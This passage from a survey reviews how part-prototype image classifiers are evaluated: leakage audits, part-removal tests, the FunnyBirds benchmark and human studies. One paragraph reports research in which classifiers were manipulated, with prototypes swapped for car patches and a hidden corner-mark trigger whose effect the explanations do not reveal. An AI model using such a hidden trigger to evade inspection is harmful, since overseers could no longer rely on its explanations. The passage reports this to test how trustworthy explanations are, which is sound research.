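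This evidence is weaker than the evidence from faces. The averages count ten findings equally, and some seem to be rare in the outlined subset. RAD-DINO improves most on pneumothorax (air around the lung), from 0.40 to 0.90, but all the reported values for pneumothorax are multiples of 0.1, which suggests about ten X-rays. The decline on lung lesions, from 0.43 to 0.36, could come from a single X-ray out of 14. A part also succeeds if it touches the outline at just one point, which favors large parts over small ones. Finally, the measure compares scores from separately trained classifiers, and these scores may not be on the same scale.

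Even part specificity measures only what information the features contain. A network whose head features encode the wing's colour may not use that information to classify the species. Researchers have to test the finished classifier to find out whether it does.

### The isolation audit

Tomczyk and colleagues test whether a part's evidence comes from its own region in vision transformers. They take a trained part-based classifier and process each region of its explanation separately. The backbone receives the region's patch tokens and the class and register tokens, which hold information about the whole image, but no other patch tokens. The classifier then scores the image as usual. If the classifier's evidence had come from the regions it displays, its accuracy would stay the same.

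They also retrain the last layers of the backbone and the classifier with the regions still isolated, to measure how much accuracy the same design could reach without leakage. The table gives the results on CUB. Tomczyk and colleagues trained all the networks themselves with the original code. Sum-of-Parts (SOP) is a classifier that processes groups of patches separately by design.

| Network | Accuracy, whole image (%) | Accuracy, regions isolated (%) | Accuracy, retrained in isolation (%) |
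|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9 | 42.6 | 54.3 |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0 | 35.7 | 43.1 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5 | 0.7 | 15.4 |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8 | 55.9 | 85.1 |
| Clustered prototypes | 89.2 | 56.6 | 80.3 |
| SOP | 80.5 | 75.5 | 87.9 |

Every network that displays learned parts lost at least 32 percentage points of accuracy. ProtoViT fell almost to 0.5%, the accuracy expected from guessing among 200 species. SOP already separates its regions, so it should pass this test, and its loss of only five points is a useful check on the method.

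ProtoViT's collapse to 0.7% is partly due to the size of its regions. Its prototypes match small neighbourhoods of patches, and a few patches of plumage may not identify a bird. When Tomczyk and colleagues gave ProtoViT the larger parts found by their own network, it reached 44.8%, which they take as proof that their procedure did not cause the collapse. But the small regions are the explanation a user sees, and they clearly did not contain the evidence for the answer.

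#### Measuring leakage in the evidence itself

Accuracy is an indirect measure, since a network can lose much of its evidence and still get the right answer. Tomczyk and colleagues therefore also use two measures that compare the evidence credited to each part before and after they remove pixels from the photograph.

- **Cross-part conflation** shows how much the credited evidence changes when all the other parts disappear. For each part, they keep its own pixels, remove the other regions and record the absolute change in its evidence. They add up the changes and divide by the total original evidence.
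- **Retained evidence** shows how much credit a part keeps when its own pixels disappear. They remove one part at a time, record the evidence still credited to it, add up the results and divide by the same total.

Take a bird with three parts.

| | Head | Wing | Tail | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence in the full photograph | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Evidence with only that part left | 2 | 3 | 2 | |
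| Change | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Evidence with only that part removed | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |

The cross-part conflation is 3/10, or 30%, and the retained evidence is 8/10, or 80%. In this example, the wing's evidence does not depend on the other parts being visible, but two-thirds of the wing's credit remains after its pixels are removed.

Tomczyk and colleagues ran both measures on 200 CUB test photographs, removing pixels by painting them in the mean colour, blurring them or replacing them with noise. The table leaves out the noise results, which were mostly close to those for the mean colour. The last two rows show their own network, IsoPartFormer, first with ordinary self-attention and then with its parts isolated.

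| Network | Conflation, mean colour (%) | Conflation, blur (%) | Retained, mean colour (%) | Retained, blur (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 49.0 | 52.3 | 83.7 | 86.6 |
| ProtoPFormer | 33.9 | 38.5 | 83.7 | 86.0 |
| ProtoViT | 9.8 | 11.2 | 82.5 | 87.5 |
| PDiscoFormer | 42.8 | 21.0 | 66.0 | 108.4 |
| Clustered prototypes | 20.7 | 8.3 | 85.6 | 96.8 |
| SOP | 1.7 | 1.8 | 11.6 | 20.1 |
| IsoPartFormer, ordinary attention | 20.4 | 11.9 | 86.0 | 94.7 |
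| IsoPartFormer, isolated parts | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 18.8 |

Conflation is the more trustworthy measure of leakage. If each part's evidence depends only on its own pixels, conflation is exactly zero. A nonzero value means the rest of the image had some influence.

Evidence that remains after blurring is harder to interpret, because it need not come from elsewhere in the image. The isolated IsoPartFormer keeps 18.8% of its evidence after blurring, although nothing can leak in from outside the part. A blurred wing still has the wing's colours, and even a flat grey patch has some similarity to a prototype. PDiscoFormer's 108.4% means that blurring the parts slightly increased the total evidence credited to them. This is odd, but we can infer little from it about where the evidence comes from.

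ProtoViT's evidence for a part hardly changes when the other parts disappear, or when the part itself does. A large constant in the scores would produce this pattern. Suppose a prototype gives 9 points to any patch and up to 1 more for a real match. If its score falls from 9.8 to 9 when the other parts disappear, the conflation is only 8%, but the prototype has lost everything that distinguished one species from another. If the score instead falls from 9.8 to 9 when its own pixels disappear, the prototype keeps 92% of its score without any leakage. A separate check could show whether ProtoViT's scores work like this, for example by subtracting the score each prototype gives to a blank image. Without that check, ProtoViT's loss of accuracy when parts are isolated is better evidence of leakage than either percentage.

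The constant cannot explain all of the retained evidence. IsoPartFormer's two versions share the same design and parts but differ in whether the parts can exchange information. The version with ordinary attention retained 86.0% of its evidence, while the version with isolated parts retained 5.9%. At least in the version with ordinary attention, most of the retained evidence must have come from elsewhere in the image.

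### How much the audit proves

A network may fail on an isolated patch because it never saw one in training, even if it does not normally take evidence from outside the region. This is a known problem for tests that remove pixels. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) studies how blacking out pixels can bias such tests, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, notes that a network may base its prediction on the pattern of the mask instead of the remaining pixels. Filling a region with its mean colour doesn't necessarily remove its information either, since the outline can still show the shape of a wing.

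The audit avoids part of this problem by leaving patches out instead of painting over them. Jain and colleagues recommend transformers because they can process an incomplete set of patches. A convolutional network needs a value for every pixel, so researchers can apply the conflation measure to it but not this form of isolation. The ProtoPNet in the audit uses a small transformer backbone, so its results do not carry over directly to the original convolutional version.

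If the beak's features depend only on the beak's patches, removing all the other patches leaves those features unchanged, even if the resulting input is unfamiliar to the network. Any loss of accuracy therefore proves that the features depended on the rest of the image, but not how they depended on it. The beak's features may have contained the colour of the legs, or the network may need a full set of patches to work normally.

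Retraining helps separate these possibilities. PDiscoFormer lost 33 points when its parts were isolated and regained 29 after retraining, so its parts contain almost enough information to identify the species on their own. Much of its initial loss may have come from unfamiliar inputs, or from the model spreading information across regions when the task did not require it. ProtoPNet regained only 12 of its 40 lost points, and ProtoViT 15 of 82. These two probably need information from outside their regions, although Tomczyk and colleagues retrained only the last layers, and longer or deeper retraining might recover more.

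Using blur instead of the mean colour as the fill halved conflation for PDiscoFormer and cut it by more than half for clustered prototypes, but hardly changed it for ProtoPNet. Blur leaves the colours of the other parts visible, so it should have a smaller effect. The percentages are best read as a sign that leakage exists rather than as the exact share of the evidence that leaked. Conflation stayed at or above 8% for all five part-based competitors with every fill.

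The backbones also differ. ProtoPNet, ProtoPFormer and ProtoViT use a smaller transformer that may handle isolated patches less well than DINOv2 does, so the table does not show that PDiscoFormer's design leaks less than ProtoPNet's. Comparisons between networks with the same backbone are more reliable. PDiscoFormer and clustered prototypes do equally well in isolation on CUB, but on Stanford Cars PDiscoFormer reaches 30.8% and clustered prototypes reach 1.9%. After retraining, these figures rise to 88.1% and 21.9%. How much a design depends on leakage evidently varies with the dataset.

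Some of the networks were also weak before isolation. On FGVC-Aircraft, a dataset of aircraft models, PDiscoFormer reached only 50.6% with the whole image and 84.7% after retraining in isolation. Removing information should not make a well-trained network 34 points better, so the original training had probably gone wrong. This result distorts the average over the 11 datasets in the comparison, where PDiscoFormer appears to lose only 0.7 points from isolation with retraining, from 87.8% to 87.1%. Without FGVC-Aircraft, it loses about four, from 91.5% to 87.4%. The CUB results do not have this problem, since PDiscoFormer's 88.8% agrees with the accuracy its developers reported. But Tomczyk and colleagues ran the audit to support a rival design, so a replication by another group would make the results more secure.

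### Whether context is a fault

A defender of these networks could accept all the results but deny that they matter, because people use context too. A birdwatcher shown only a small patch of grey feathers might not know whether it belongs to the wing or the back, and would want to see the rest of the bird before judging it. Similarly, a network seems to do nothing wrong if it uses the surroundings to recognise the patch as a wing and then judges the wing by its own pattern.

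But the same mechanism can also bring in evidence about other parts, such as the colour of the legs. The isolation audit cannot distinguish this from context that helps recognise the part itself, because both raise conflation and lower accuracy in isolation. Part specificity comes closer to distinguishing them. Knowing that a patch belongs to a mouth does not reveal whether the person is wearing a hat, yet with late masking the mouth's features can help predict it. So at least some of what leaks in is evidence about other parts.

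Context also improves predictions. Aniraj and colleagues predicted facial attributes on CelebA from isolated parts with a mean average precision of 63.5%, compared with 72.0% for a network that used features from the whole image. Adding the two sets of scores raised it to 73.9%. On birds, isolating the parts lowered the score by only half a point, and the combination again did best.

Using context is not always an error, but an explanation is wrong if it credits the beak with evidence that came from the whole bird. An explanation could list the contribution of context separately. IsoPartFormer, for instance, credits a pair of parts with the evidence they provide together, and the combined scores on CelebA would need a separate entry for the whole face. A user could then see how much of the decision depended on the parts and how much on everything else.

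## Testing whether the credited parts drive the decision

Suppose a part-based classifier gives a species a score of 10 and credits 4 points to the head, 3 to the wing, 2 to the tail and 1 to the belly. The terms of any linear last layer add up exactly, so the sum doesn't show that the score would be 4 points lower without the head. If information leaks between parts, removing the head can change the wing's term and leave much of the head's own term in place. To find out what a part contributes, researchers have to change the part and see how the score changes.

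### Removing one part at a time

The simplest test removes one part, records how far the class score falls, restores the part and moves on to the next. Spearman's rank correlation then compares the order of the falls with the order of the credited contributions. It is 1 if the two orders agree, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. With n parts, and d as the difference between a part's two ranks,

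ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The table applies this to the example, with invented falls.

| Part | Credited contribution | Fall when removed | Rank by credit | Rank by fall | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 4 | 1.0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Wing | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Tail | 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Belly | 1 | 2.0 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 10, so ρ = 1 − 60/60 = 0. The contributions add up exactly but give no information about which part matters most. However, the measure ignores the size of the falls. Falls of 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 would give a perfect correlation, even though removing any one part would hardly change the score.

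Tomczyk and colleagues ran this test on 200 CUB test photographs. The table also includes their results for deletion and insertion, explained below.

| Network | Rank correlation | Deletion gain (points) | Insertion gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 0.17 | 10.7 | 9.5 |
| ProtoPFormer | 0.14 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| ProtoViT | 0.11 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| PDiscoFormer | 0.34 | 12.0 | 10.4 |
| Clustered prototypes (Zhu and colleagues) | 0.23 | 9.0 | 9.3 |
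| SOP | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| IsoPartFormer | 0.94 | 15.7 | 16.7 |

For every network except IsoPartFormer, the credited contributions poorly predict what happens when a part is removed. Leakage is a likely cause. When Tomczyk and colleagues isolated the parts in an early version of their network, keeping the same frozen backbone and the same parts, the correlation rose from 0.53 to 0.85. Fine-tuning the finished design with ordinary attention, which lets parts exchange information, gave a correlation of only 0.31, compared with 0.90 for the isolated version. The same isolated network scores 0.94 in the main comparison, so small differences deserve little weight.

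SOP also isolates its groups of patches but has the lowest correlation in the table, so isolation alone is not enough. SOP chooses its groups separately for each image, so removing one group may change the others, but this is only a guess.

Part size may also have helped IsoPartFormer. It weights each part's term by the share of the bird that the part covers, and painting over a large part probably lowers the score more in any network. Size is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the early version with ordinary attention reached only 0.53 with the same parts, but ranking the parts by area alone would still be a useful baseline. Tomczyk and colleagues were testing their own design, as in the isolation audit, so the 0.94 also needs replication.

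### Removing and restoring parts in order

Removing one part at a time can understate the importance of parts that provide the same evidence. If either the head or the wing is enough to identify a bird, removing one of them changes little, and both seem unimportant. Deletion curves address this by removing parts cumulatively, starting with the one with the most credit. If the credit is right, the network's confidence should fall early. Insertion curves start with all the parts missing and restore them in the same order, so confidence should rise early.

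Tomczyk and colleagues report the deletion gain, which is how much lower the average confidence is when parts are removed in order of credit than when they are removed in random order. For example, suppose a bird has three parts and confidence in the species starts at 90%. If confidence falls to 50%, 30% and 10% as the parts are removed in order of credit, the average of the four values is 45%. If it falls to 70%, 50% and 10% in a random order, the average is 55%, so the deletion gain is 10 points.

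ProtoPNet has a rank correlation of only 0.17, yet it reaches about two-thirds of IsoPartFormer's deletion gain. A network can score well on these curves by ranking one or two decisive parts near the top, even if it orders the rest badly. It can also score well by crediting its largest regions most, since removing those first erases more of the bird. ProtoViT's regions are tiny, so removing a few of them may barely change the prediction, whatever the order. The gains therefore depend on the number and size of the regions as well as on the quality of the credit.

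### Randomising the weights and swapping parts

An explanation that stays the same after a network's learned weights are randomised cannot describe what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues proposed testing saliency maps this way in 2018. Tomczyk and colleagues applied the test to IsoPartFormer by replacing the class prototypes with random values, then also randomising the layers they had fine-tuned. The rank correlation between contributions before and after randomisation fell to zero on CUB and FGVC-Aircraft, and accuracy fell almost to chance.

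This test is easy to pass. ProtoPNet would probably pass it too, since its contributions also depend on its prototypes, however much information leaks between regions. Passing therefore adds little to the removal results, although failing would be strong evidence against an explanation.

In the more demanding swap test, Tomczyk and colleagues replaced one part of a bird with the same part from a photograph of another species, and checked which species the part's own term then favoured. Across the fine-grained datasets, the term favoured the donor's class in 57% to 80% of cases and the original class in at most 0.5%. In the rest it favoured a third class, which is unsurprising because many species have similar wings or tails. The terms of the other parts changed by at most 0.044.

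The swap shows that a part's term changes with the part's content, but not that the term decides the classification, since a gull with a tern's tail may still score highest as a gull.

### Whether removing parts is a fair test

Removal tests, like the isolation audit, may measure a network's reaction to unfamiliar images. *Tell me why* (Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues, 2025) also raises this objection. Swapping parts avoids leaving a hole, but a pasted wing can have visible seams and the wrong lighting.

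The objection also complicates the comparison between isolated parts and ordinary attention. A hole in the image can disturb the features of every other part under ordinary attention, but only the terms that include the missing part when parts are isolated. Some of the rise from 0.53 to 0.85 may reflect better resistance to strange images rather than only more accurate credit on normal ones.

But parts are often missing in ordinary photographs, where a branch may hide a bird's feet or the frame may cut off its tail. A user who sees 4 points beside the head will expect the answer to depend on the head. A low correlation, whatever its cause, shows that this expectation would often be wrong when something covers a part. The objection is stronger if we treat the measured falls as the parts' true importance in an intact photograph.

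### FunnyBirds

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, address the objection by making missing parts a normal feature of the data. Their program assembles cartoon-like birds by attaching parts to a neutral body, choosing from 4 beaks, 3 kinds of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings. They chose 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations as classes and rendered 50,000 training and 500 test images with varied viewpoints, lighting and background objects. Because they control the rendering, they can remove a beak and leave the rest of the scene unchanged.

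Half of the training images were also missing randomly chosen parts. An incomplete bird may fit several classes, so the network learns to give equal probability to every class that contains all the remaining parts. Removing a part from a test image then produces a kind of image that the network was trained on.

The benchmark measures three properties of an explanation, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

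- **Completeness** combines four checks. The parts marked as important should include enough to identify the species, keeping only those parts should preserve the prediction, and removing them should change it. The fourth check penalises marking parts or background objects whose removal lowers the class score by less than 5%. Without it, an explanation could do well by highlighting the whole bird.
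- **Correctness** is the rank correlation between each part's credit and the fall in the class score when the part disappears, rescaled so that 0.5 means no correlation.
- **Contrastivity** uses two other classes that each share two different parts with the bird. The explanation for each class should give more credit to the two parts that belong to that class.

The drop in class score when a part is removed only approximates the part's true importance, as Hesse and colleagues acknowledge, because removing parts one at a time assumes that each contributes independently. If two parts can replace each other, this version of the ground truth will underrate both.

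#### A correction to ProtoPNet's scores

In the original results, ProtoPNet had a correctness of 0.24, which corresponds to a rank correlation of −0.52, so parts with more credit tended to matter less. Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024), in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, attribute this score to an error in the benchmark's code. The table compares the original scores with theirs. The completeness scores and means in the last two columns are averages of their individual results, calculated as the benchmark prescribes.

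| ProtoPNet on FunnyBirds | Original | Corrected, boxes | Corrected, similarity maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Correctness | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Contrastivity | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Mean | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

The last two columns describe the same network, with its evidence drawn either as a box or as a similarity map. A box spreads a prototype's credit evenly over everything inside it, which can include parts the prototype hardly matched. In one example, the box covered almost the whole bird and gave the eyes 333 points of importance, while the similarity map gave them none. Part of a poor score can therefore come from how the evidence is drawn.

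The correction affects how newer results compare with ProtoPNet's. Janusz and colleagues report a mean of 0.73 for ProtoQuant, which matches patches with a list of prototypes learned on a frozen backbone, compared with 0.68 for InfoDisent and 0.48 for ProtoPNet. But 0.48 is ProtoPNet's original score, and its corrected mean is 0.69 or 0.74, depending on the drawing. These figures therefore do not establish that ProtoQuant's explanations are better. A fair comparison would score all three networks with the corrected code and the same kind of drawing.

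The corrected correctness scores correspond to rank correlations of 0.50 and 0.66, well above the 0.17 that ProtoPNet reached on CUB. The two tests differ in many ways. FunnyBirds has a few clearly separated parts, and the gaps left by removing them are familiar to the model. Its ProtoPNet also uses a ResNet-50 backbone, while the CUB version uses a small transformer. The backbone can matter a lot. Opłatek and colleagues trained three ProtoPNets of their own, all at least 93% accurate. Correctness was 0.73 with ResNet-50 but only 0.48 with VGG19 and 0.49 with DenseNet169, scores that mean almost no correlation.

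Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method, and BagNet had the highest mean score. BagNet classifies small squares of the image separately and adds up the results, so its ranking supports the idea that local processing makes credit more reliable. But its correctness score of 0.76 corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.52. Hesse and colleagues recommend using the benchmark alongside tests on natural images.

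### Replacing bird prototypes with cars

The tests above examine the highlighted region of the new image, the "this" in "this looks like that". The picture of the prototype, the "that", can also be misleading. In a separate check on FunnyBirds, Hesse and colleagues compared 1,000 patches highlighted by ProtoPNet with the prototypes they supposedly resembled. Only 510 had any kind of part in common with the prototype's patch.

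Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, show that a network can stay accurate even when its explanations make no sense. They took three ProtoViTs trained to recognise bird species, replaced the prototypes with patches from photographs of cars, and adjusted the networks. The explanations then matched, for example, a bird's eye with a headlight. Two of the networks still classified birds almost as well as before, with accuracy falling from 87.2% to 85.7% and from 86.1% to 83.6%. The smallest fell from 84.5% to 77.8%.

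Projection ties each prototype to a real image patch, but a patch showing part of a car also meets that condition. The last layer combines about 2,000 similarity scores, so it can probably separate species even if few of the scores correspond to anything a birdwatcher would recognise.

The experiment does not show that ordinary bird prototypes are meaningless, because Baniecki and Biecek had full access to the networks and set out to make the prototypes uninformative. Some of the substitutes may also have kept a real visual property. For example, one prototype seemed to respond to the colour orange on both birds and cars, and orange can help identify a bird. However, a user shown only an orange car would struggle to work out that the colour was what mattered.

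PIP-Net does not project its prototypes onto stored patches, so this manipulation does not apply to it. But in experiments on medical images, Baniecki and Biecek trained PIP-Nets to change their answers when a small mark appeared in a corner, and the explanations did not show the mark. Someone checking a network from an untrusted source therefore cannot rely on its explanations to reveal such a trigger, even if its prototypes look sensible and it is highly accurate on ordinary images.

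## Testing the explanations on people

Researchers can test whether an explanation helps people with a task. People can also identify parts that annotators didn't label. In Turbé and colleagues' study of their own network, ProtoFM, 50 random matches for each prototype were sorted by what they showed. On average, 86% of a prototype's matches fell into its most common category. One prototype responded to text in the photographs, such as a signature. CUB has no keypoint for signatures, so a keypoint score would have shown only that this prototype missed the bird.

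Researchers use four main tasks, and people can do well on each of them for the wrong reasons.

| Task | What success is meant to show | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a prototype, or its match, looks right | the pictures make sense to people | patches that look right but do not drive the decision |
| Tell correct predictions from incorrect ones | the explanation helps users catch mistakes | comparing whole photographs and ignoring the parts |
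| Predict the network's output | people can get from the evidence to the answer | class labels printed beside the prototypes |
| Find the same part in a new image | people have learned what the part is | wrong options that are easy to rule out |

### Catching wrong predictions

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations from ProtoPNet, ProtoTree, BagNet and Grad-CAM on nearly 1,000 participants. Grad-CAM draws a heat map for an already trained network. In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct. They found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing.

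The agreement task measures trust, but not whether the trust is justified, since someone who believes every prediction will be right whenever the network is right. The main test was therefore the distinction task, in which participants saw four predictions for the same photograph, each with its own explanation, and had to pick the correct one. They were right about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The explanations therefore contained some useful information, but participants still chose wrongly more often than not.

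To keep participants from using what they already knew, Kim and colleagues hid the class names and used bird species, which few non-experts can tell apart. They also simplified the explanations. ProtoTree has 511 decision nodes on CUB, which overwhelmed people in a trial run, so participants made only the last two decisions themselves. For ProtoPNet, participants saw the matching regions without most of the technical detail. Full explanations might have been harder to follow but would have contained more of the information behind the prediction.

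Participants still preferred a network with explanations, and would have switched to one without them only if it were 6.2% to 10.9% more accurate. This is worrying because the explanations did little to help them recognise errors.

Tomczyk and colleagues used the same kind of task in a pilot study of IsoPartFormer, their network with isolated parts. The 33 participants looked at photographs from CUB, tried to pick the true species from four candidates, and predicted the network's answer.

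| Explanation | True species picked, all trials (%) | True species picked, network correct (%) | Network's answer predicted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IsoPartFormer | 43.4 | 57.1 | 51.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 40.4 | 49.0 | 38.4 |
| ProtoViT | 39.4 | 54.0 | 46.5 |
| PDiscoFormer | 25.3 | 30.0 | 33.3 |

The percentages are consistent with 99 answers per method, or three per person. If so, participants answered 43 questions correctly with IsoPartFormer and 40 with Grad-CAM, a difference that could easily be chance. Reliably detecting a true difference of three percentage points would take more than 4,000 answers per method. The only significant difference the paper reports is with PDiscoFormer (p = 0.02), whose participants did no better than guessing. PDiscoFormer has no stored prototype pictures, which may have left participants with little to compare.

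Judging from the figures, the network seems to have been right in about half the trials. If so, participants picked the true species in 20% to 32% of the trials where it was wrong, depending on the method. With about 50 such trials per method, none of these results is clearly different from guessing. The explanations seem to have helped people mainly when the network was right, although catching its mistakes is the more useful skill.

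Participants' confidence was slightly more encouraging. With IsoPartFormer, it averaged 2.95 for correct answers and 2.32 for incorrect ones, a wider gap than with any other method. With PDiscoFormer, people were more confident when they were wrong.

### Judging prototypes and their matches

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* criticises HIVE for asking participants to rate vague qualities on a fine scale, since people may disagree about what each point means. It also objects to ProtoPNet's rectangles, which can include part of the bird even when the prototype responded only to the background. In its own experiments, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw more closely outlined patches from two methods and chose the better one, both or neither. Before starting, they had to answer seven practice questions correctly, and two of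 every ten later questions checked their attention.

The study covered seven methods on CUB, Stanford Cars and a set of cats, dogs and their wild relatives from ImageNet. SPARROW is a variant of ProtoPNet that discourages similar prototypes, and ACE collects recurring image segments but doesn't classify. The table combines the three datasets. The paper reports judgments on 1,304 pairs of prototypes, 1,984 pairs of matches and 607 explanations, but not the number of workers who made them.

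| Method | Prototype acceptable (%) | Prototype and match similar (%) | Network's answer predicted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2 | 43.0 | 92.9 |
| ProtoTree | 89.6 | 35.0 | not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5 | 40.4 | 96.0 |
| ProtoPool | 61.1 | 31.7 | 48.8 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3 | 35.0 | 89.9 |
| ACE | 53.3 | 30.6 | not tested |
| SPARROW | 51.8 | 36.7 | 85.4 |

Workers accepted most prototypes but rejected most matches. The rejections matter more, because the explanation depends on the match. ProtoPNet came second on this measure, ahead of four later classifiers designed to improve on it.

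A classifier can be accurate without close matches, because a photograph only has to be closer to the right class's prototypes than to those of the other classes. In one experiment, TesNet reached about 88% accuracy on the seven ImageNet classes with one prototype per class, even though the prototypes looked very little like their matches.

The similarity figures may be somewhat too low. The instructions first asked workers to choose the closer match and only then allowed them to answer "both", so some may have left out an acceptable match because the other was closer. This can't explain the whole problem, since the prototype test had a similar layout and still gave scores up to 95%.

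ProtoTree's results show why researchers should not judge a prototype only by its own pictures. Workers accepted nearly 90% of ProtoTree's prototypes, but when Huang and colleagues checked its prototypes against CUB's keypoints, at most 21.5% were consistent. The two evaluations used different backbones, but the gap is large.

### Predicting the network's answer

The almost perfect scores for most networks in the last column of the table may overstate how well people understood the networks, because the task was easier than it sounds. Workers saw the ten most active prototypes for a photograph, each with its relative strength and the number of its species or car model, and had to guess which number the network had chosen. If seven of the ten prototypes carried the number 17, a worker could answer 17 without looking at the pictures. ProtoPool's low score fits this explanation, because its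 prototypes came with three class numbers each.

A simple control would be to hide the pictures and show only the numbers. If workers still predicted 96% of ProtoPNet's answers, the prototypes would have contributed nothing. The chance level also depends on how many different numbers appear, so it varies between questions.

The researchers also left out every photograph for which the ten prototypes could not reproduce the network's decision. This was reasonable, since nobody could infer the answer from incomplete evidence, but it inflates some networks' scores more than others. On CUB, ten prototypes reproduced only 12% of ProtoPool's decisions, and 100 of its 202 prototypes reproduced only 39%. Its score of 48.8% therefore covers only the decisions that were easiest to explain.

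In the pilot by Tomczyk and colleagues, people predicted the network's answer at most 51.5% of the time. ProtoPNet's 96.0% and IsoPartFormer's 51.5% come from tasks too different to show which network is easier to understand.

### Finding the part in a new image

Pardyl and colleagues recruited 120 native English speakers through Clickworker, another online marketplace. They compared DisParQ with PIP-Net and with CFM, a concept dictionary that names its concepts in words. Each participant answered 42 questions. In half, participants saw several patches for one learned part and rated from 1 to 5 how consistently the patches showed the same thing. In the other half, they also saw a new photograph with four marked regions and had to choose the one that belonged to the learned part, or "none of the above". The correct answer was the region where the model had located the part.

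| Method | All (%) | CUB (%) | Stanford Cars (%) | PartImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisParQ | 69.0 | 65.0 | 72.9 | 69.3 |
| PIP-Net | 60.1 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 53.2 |
| CFM | 51.5 | 50.0 | 56.7 | 48.6 |

Guessing among the four regions would give 25%, or 20% if people also guessed "none of the above". The paper's main text gives 53% for CFM instead of the 51.5% in its detailed results, a difference too small to affect the ranking. DisParQ's lead over PIP-Net was significant overall, but not on CUB.

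This is the best designed of the four tests in some respects. The learned parts came from randomly sampled test images, and each was among the four most important for the prediction in its image. All three methods used the same images and the same style of picture, and participants did not know which method they were judging. The test also measures whether people can locate the parts, not just how they rate them. On PartImageNet, participants rated all three methods about equally low for consistency, but they located DisParQ's parts 16 points more often than PIP-Net's.

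However, the 120 participants judged only 21 learned parts per method in each task, while DisParQ's dictionary has 1,024. The significance tests account for differences between people, so they suggest that another 120 participants would rank these parts the same way, but they don't show that another 21 parts would give the same ranking.

Suppose some parts are much easier to find than others, so that scores vary across parts with a standard deviation of roughly 25 percentage points. An average over 21 parts then has a standard error of about 5.5 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 7.7 points. Using the same images for all methods may reduce the error a little, but a lead of nine points would still be far from conclusive.

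Participants may also have found it easier to rule out the wrong options for DisParQ, because its regions cannot overlap. If another method had two regions covering the same wing, a participant who understood the part could still choose the wrong letter.

### Limits of human judgment

People can't see leakage. In the pilot by Tomczyk and colleagues, participants correctly predicted ProtoViT's answers almost as often as IsoPartFormer's (about 46 answers versus 51), even though ProtoViT had lost nearly all its accuracy in the isolation audit, which IsoPartFormer passes by design.

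People also can't tell from a neat set of patches whether the network chose the parts that distinguish the classes. When Turbé and colleagues tested PIP-Net on FunnyBirds, it got a perfect score for consistency but zero for contrastivity. They conclude that human assessment alone is not enough.

Most participants in these studies were probably not bird experts, and experts might find the explanations more or less useful than they did. An experienced birdwatcher might distrust an explanation after noticing that the highlighted wing bar occurs in both candidate species, or might recognise a useful mark that looks meaningless to a beginner. Online workers are suitable for testing whether two patches look alike, but less so for testing whether a radiologist would make better decisions. Turbé and colleagues note that a clinical evaluation would have to account for how clinicians work.

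The DisParQ and IsoPartFormer studies are also limited because the researchers tested their own methods. Developers know their own method best and may choose a task or layout that suits it, even without meaning to. The other two comparisons tested networks designed by other groups, which makes their mostly disappointing results more credible.

### A minimal design for a new study

A useful study can be fairly small if it uses many different images. The following design tests whether showing parts helps people recognise a bird and notice when the network is wrong:

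1. Choose 200 test photographs at random, 100 that the network classified correctly and 100 that it got wrong.
2. For each photograph, offer four unnamed candidate species, including the true one and the network's answer. Show the network's evidence for each candidate in the same format.
3. Ask which species is correct, then which one the network chose.
4. Prepare two control versions. One shows the same training photographs without highlighted parts, and the other highlights random places on the bird.
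5. Collect three answers to each question for every photograph in each version, from different people. No one should see the same photograph twice.

This gives 600 answers per version to each question and requires 60 participants, each seeing 30 photographs. If all answers were independent, about 390 per version would be enough to detect a rise from 40% to 50% in four studies out of five. But answers from the same person or about the same photograph are not independent, so the study needs the extra answers, and the analysis should allow for differences between photographs as well as between people.

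Comparing people's performance with controls matters more than comparing it with chance. People may identify a bird by comparing whole photographs, and would then do just as well without highlighted parts. If random highlights work equally well, the learned parts are not responsible for any improvement. Studies should report results for correct and incorrect predictions separately, because an explanation that makes every prediction more convincing will help people judge correct predictions but mislead them about incorrect ones.

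The researchers should choose the main comparison before collecting data and publish all the images afterwards. Ideally, a group with no stake in the network would run the study. If the network is meant for specialists, some of the participants should be specialists. Specialists will use what they know even if the species names are hidden, so the fair comparison is between their own performance with and without the parts.

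Running the isolation audit on the same 200 photographs would take little extra work. It would show whether people find explanations less convincing when their evidence comes from outside the highlighted parts.

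## What to do when the measures disagree

On CUB, PDiscoFormer locates the annotated keypoints far better than DisParQ but has lower purity. In another comparison, PDiscoFormer's parts overlap less than any other network's, but much of the evidence credited to them comes from elsewhere in the image. These results are compatible because each measure uses different information about the parts. Someone choosing a network has to know what a measure leaves out before relying on a ranking.

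### One network, several rankings

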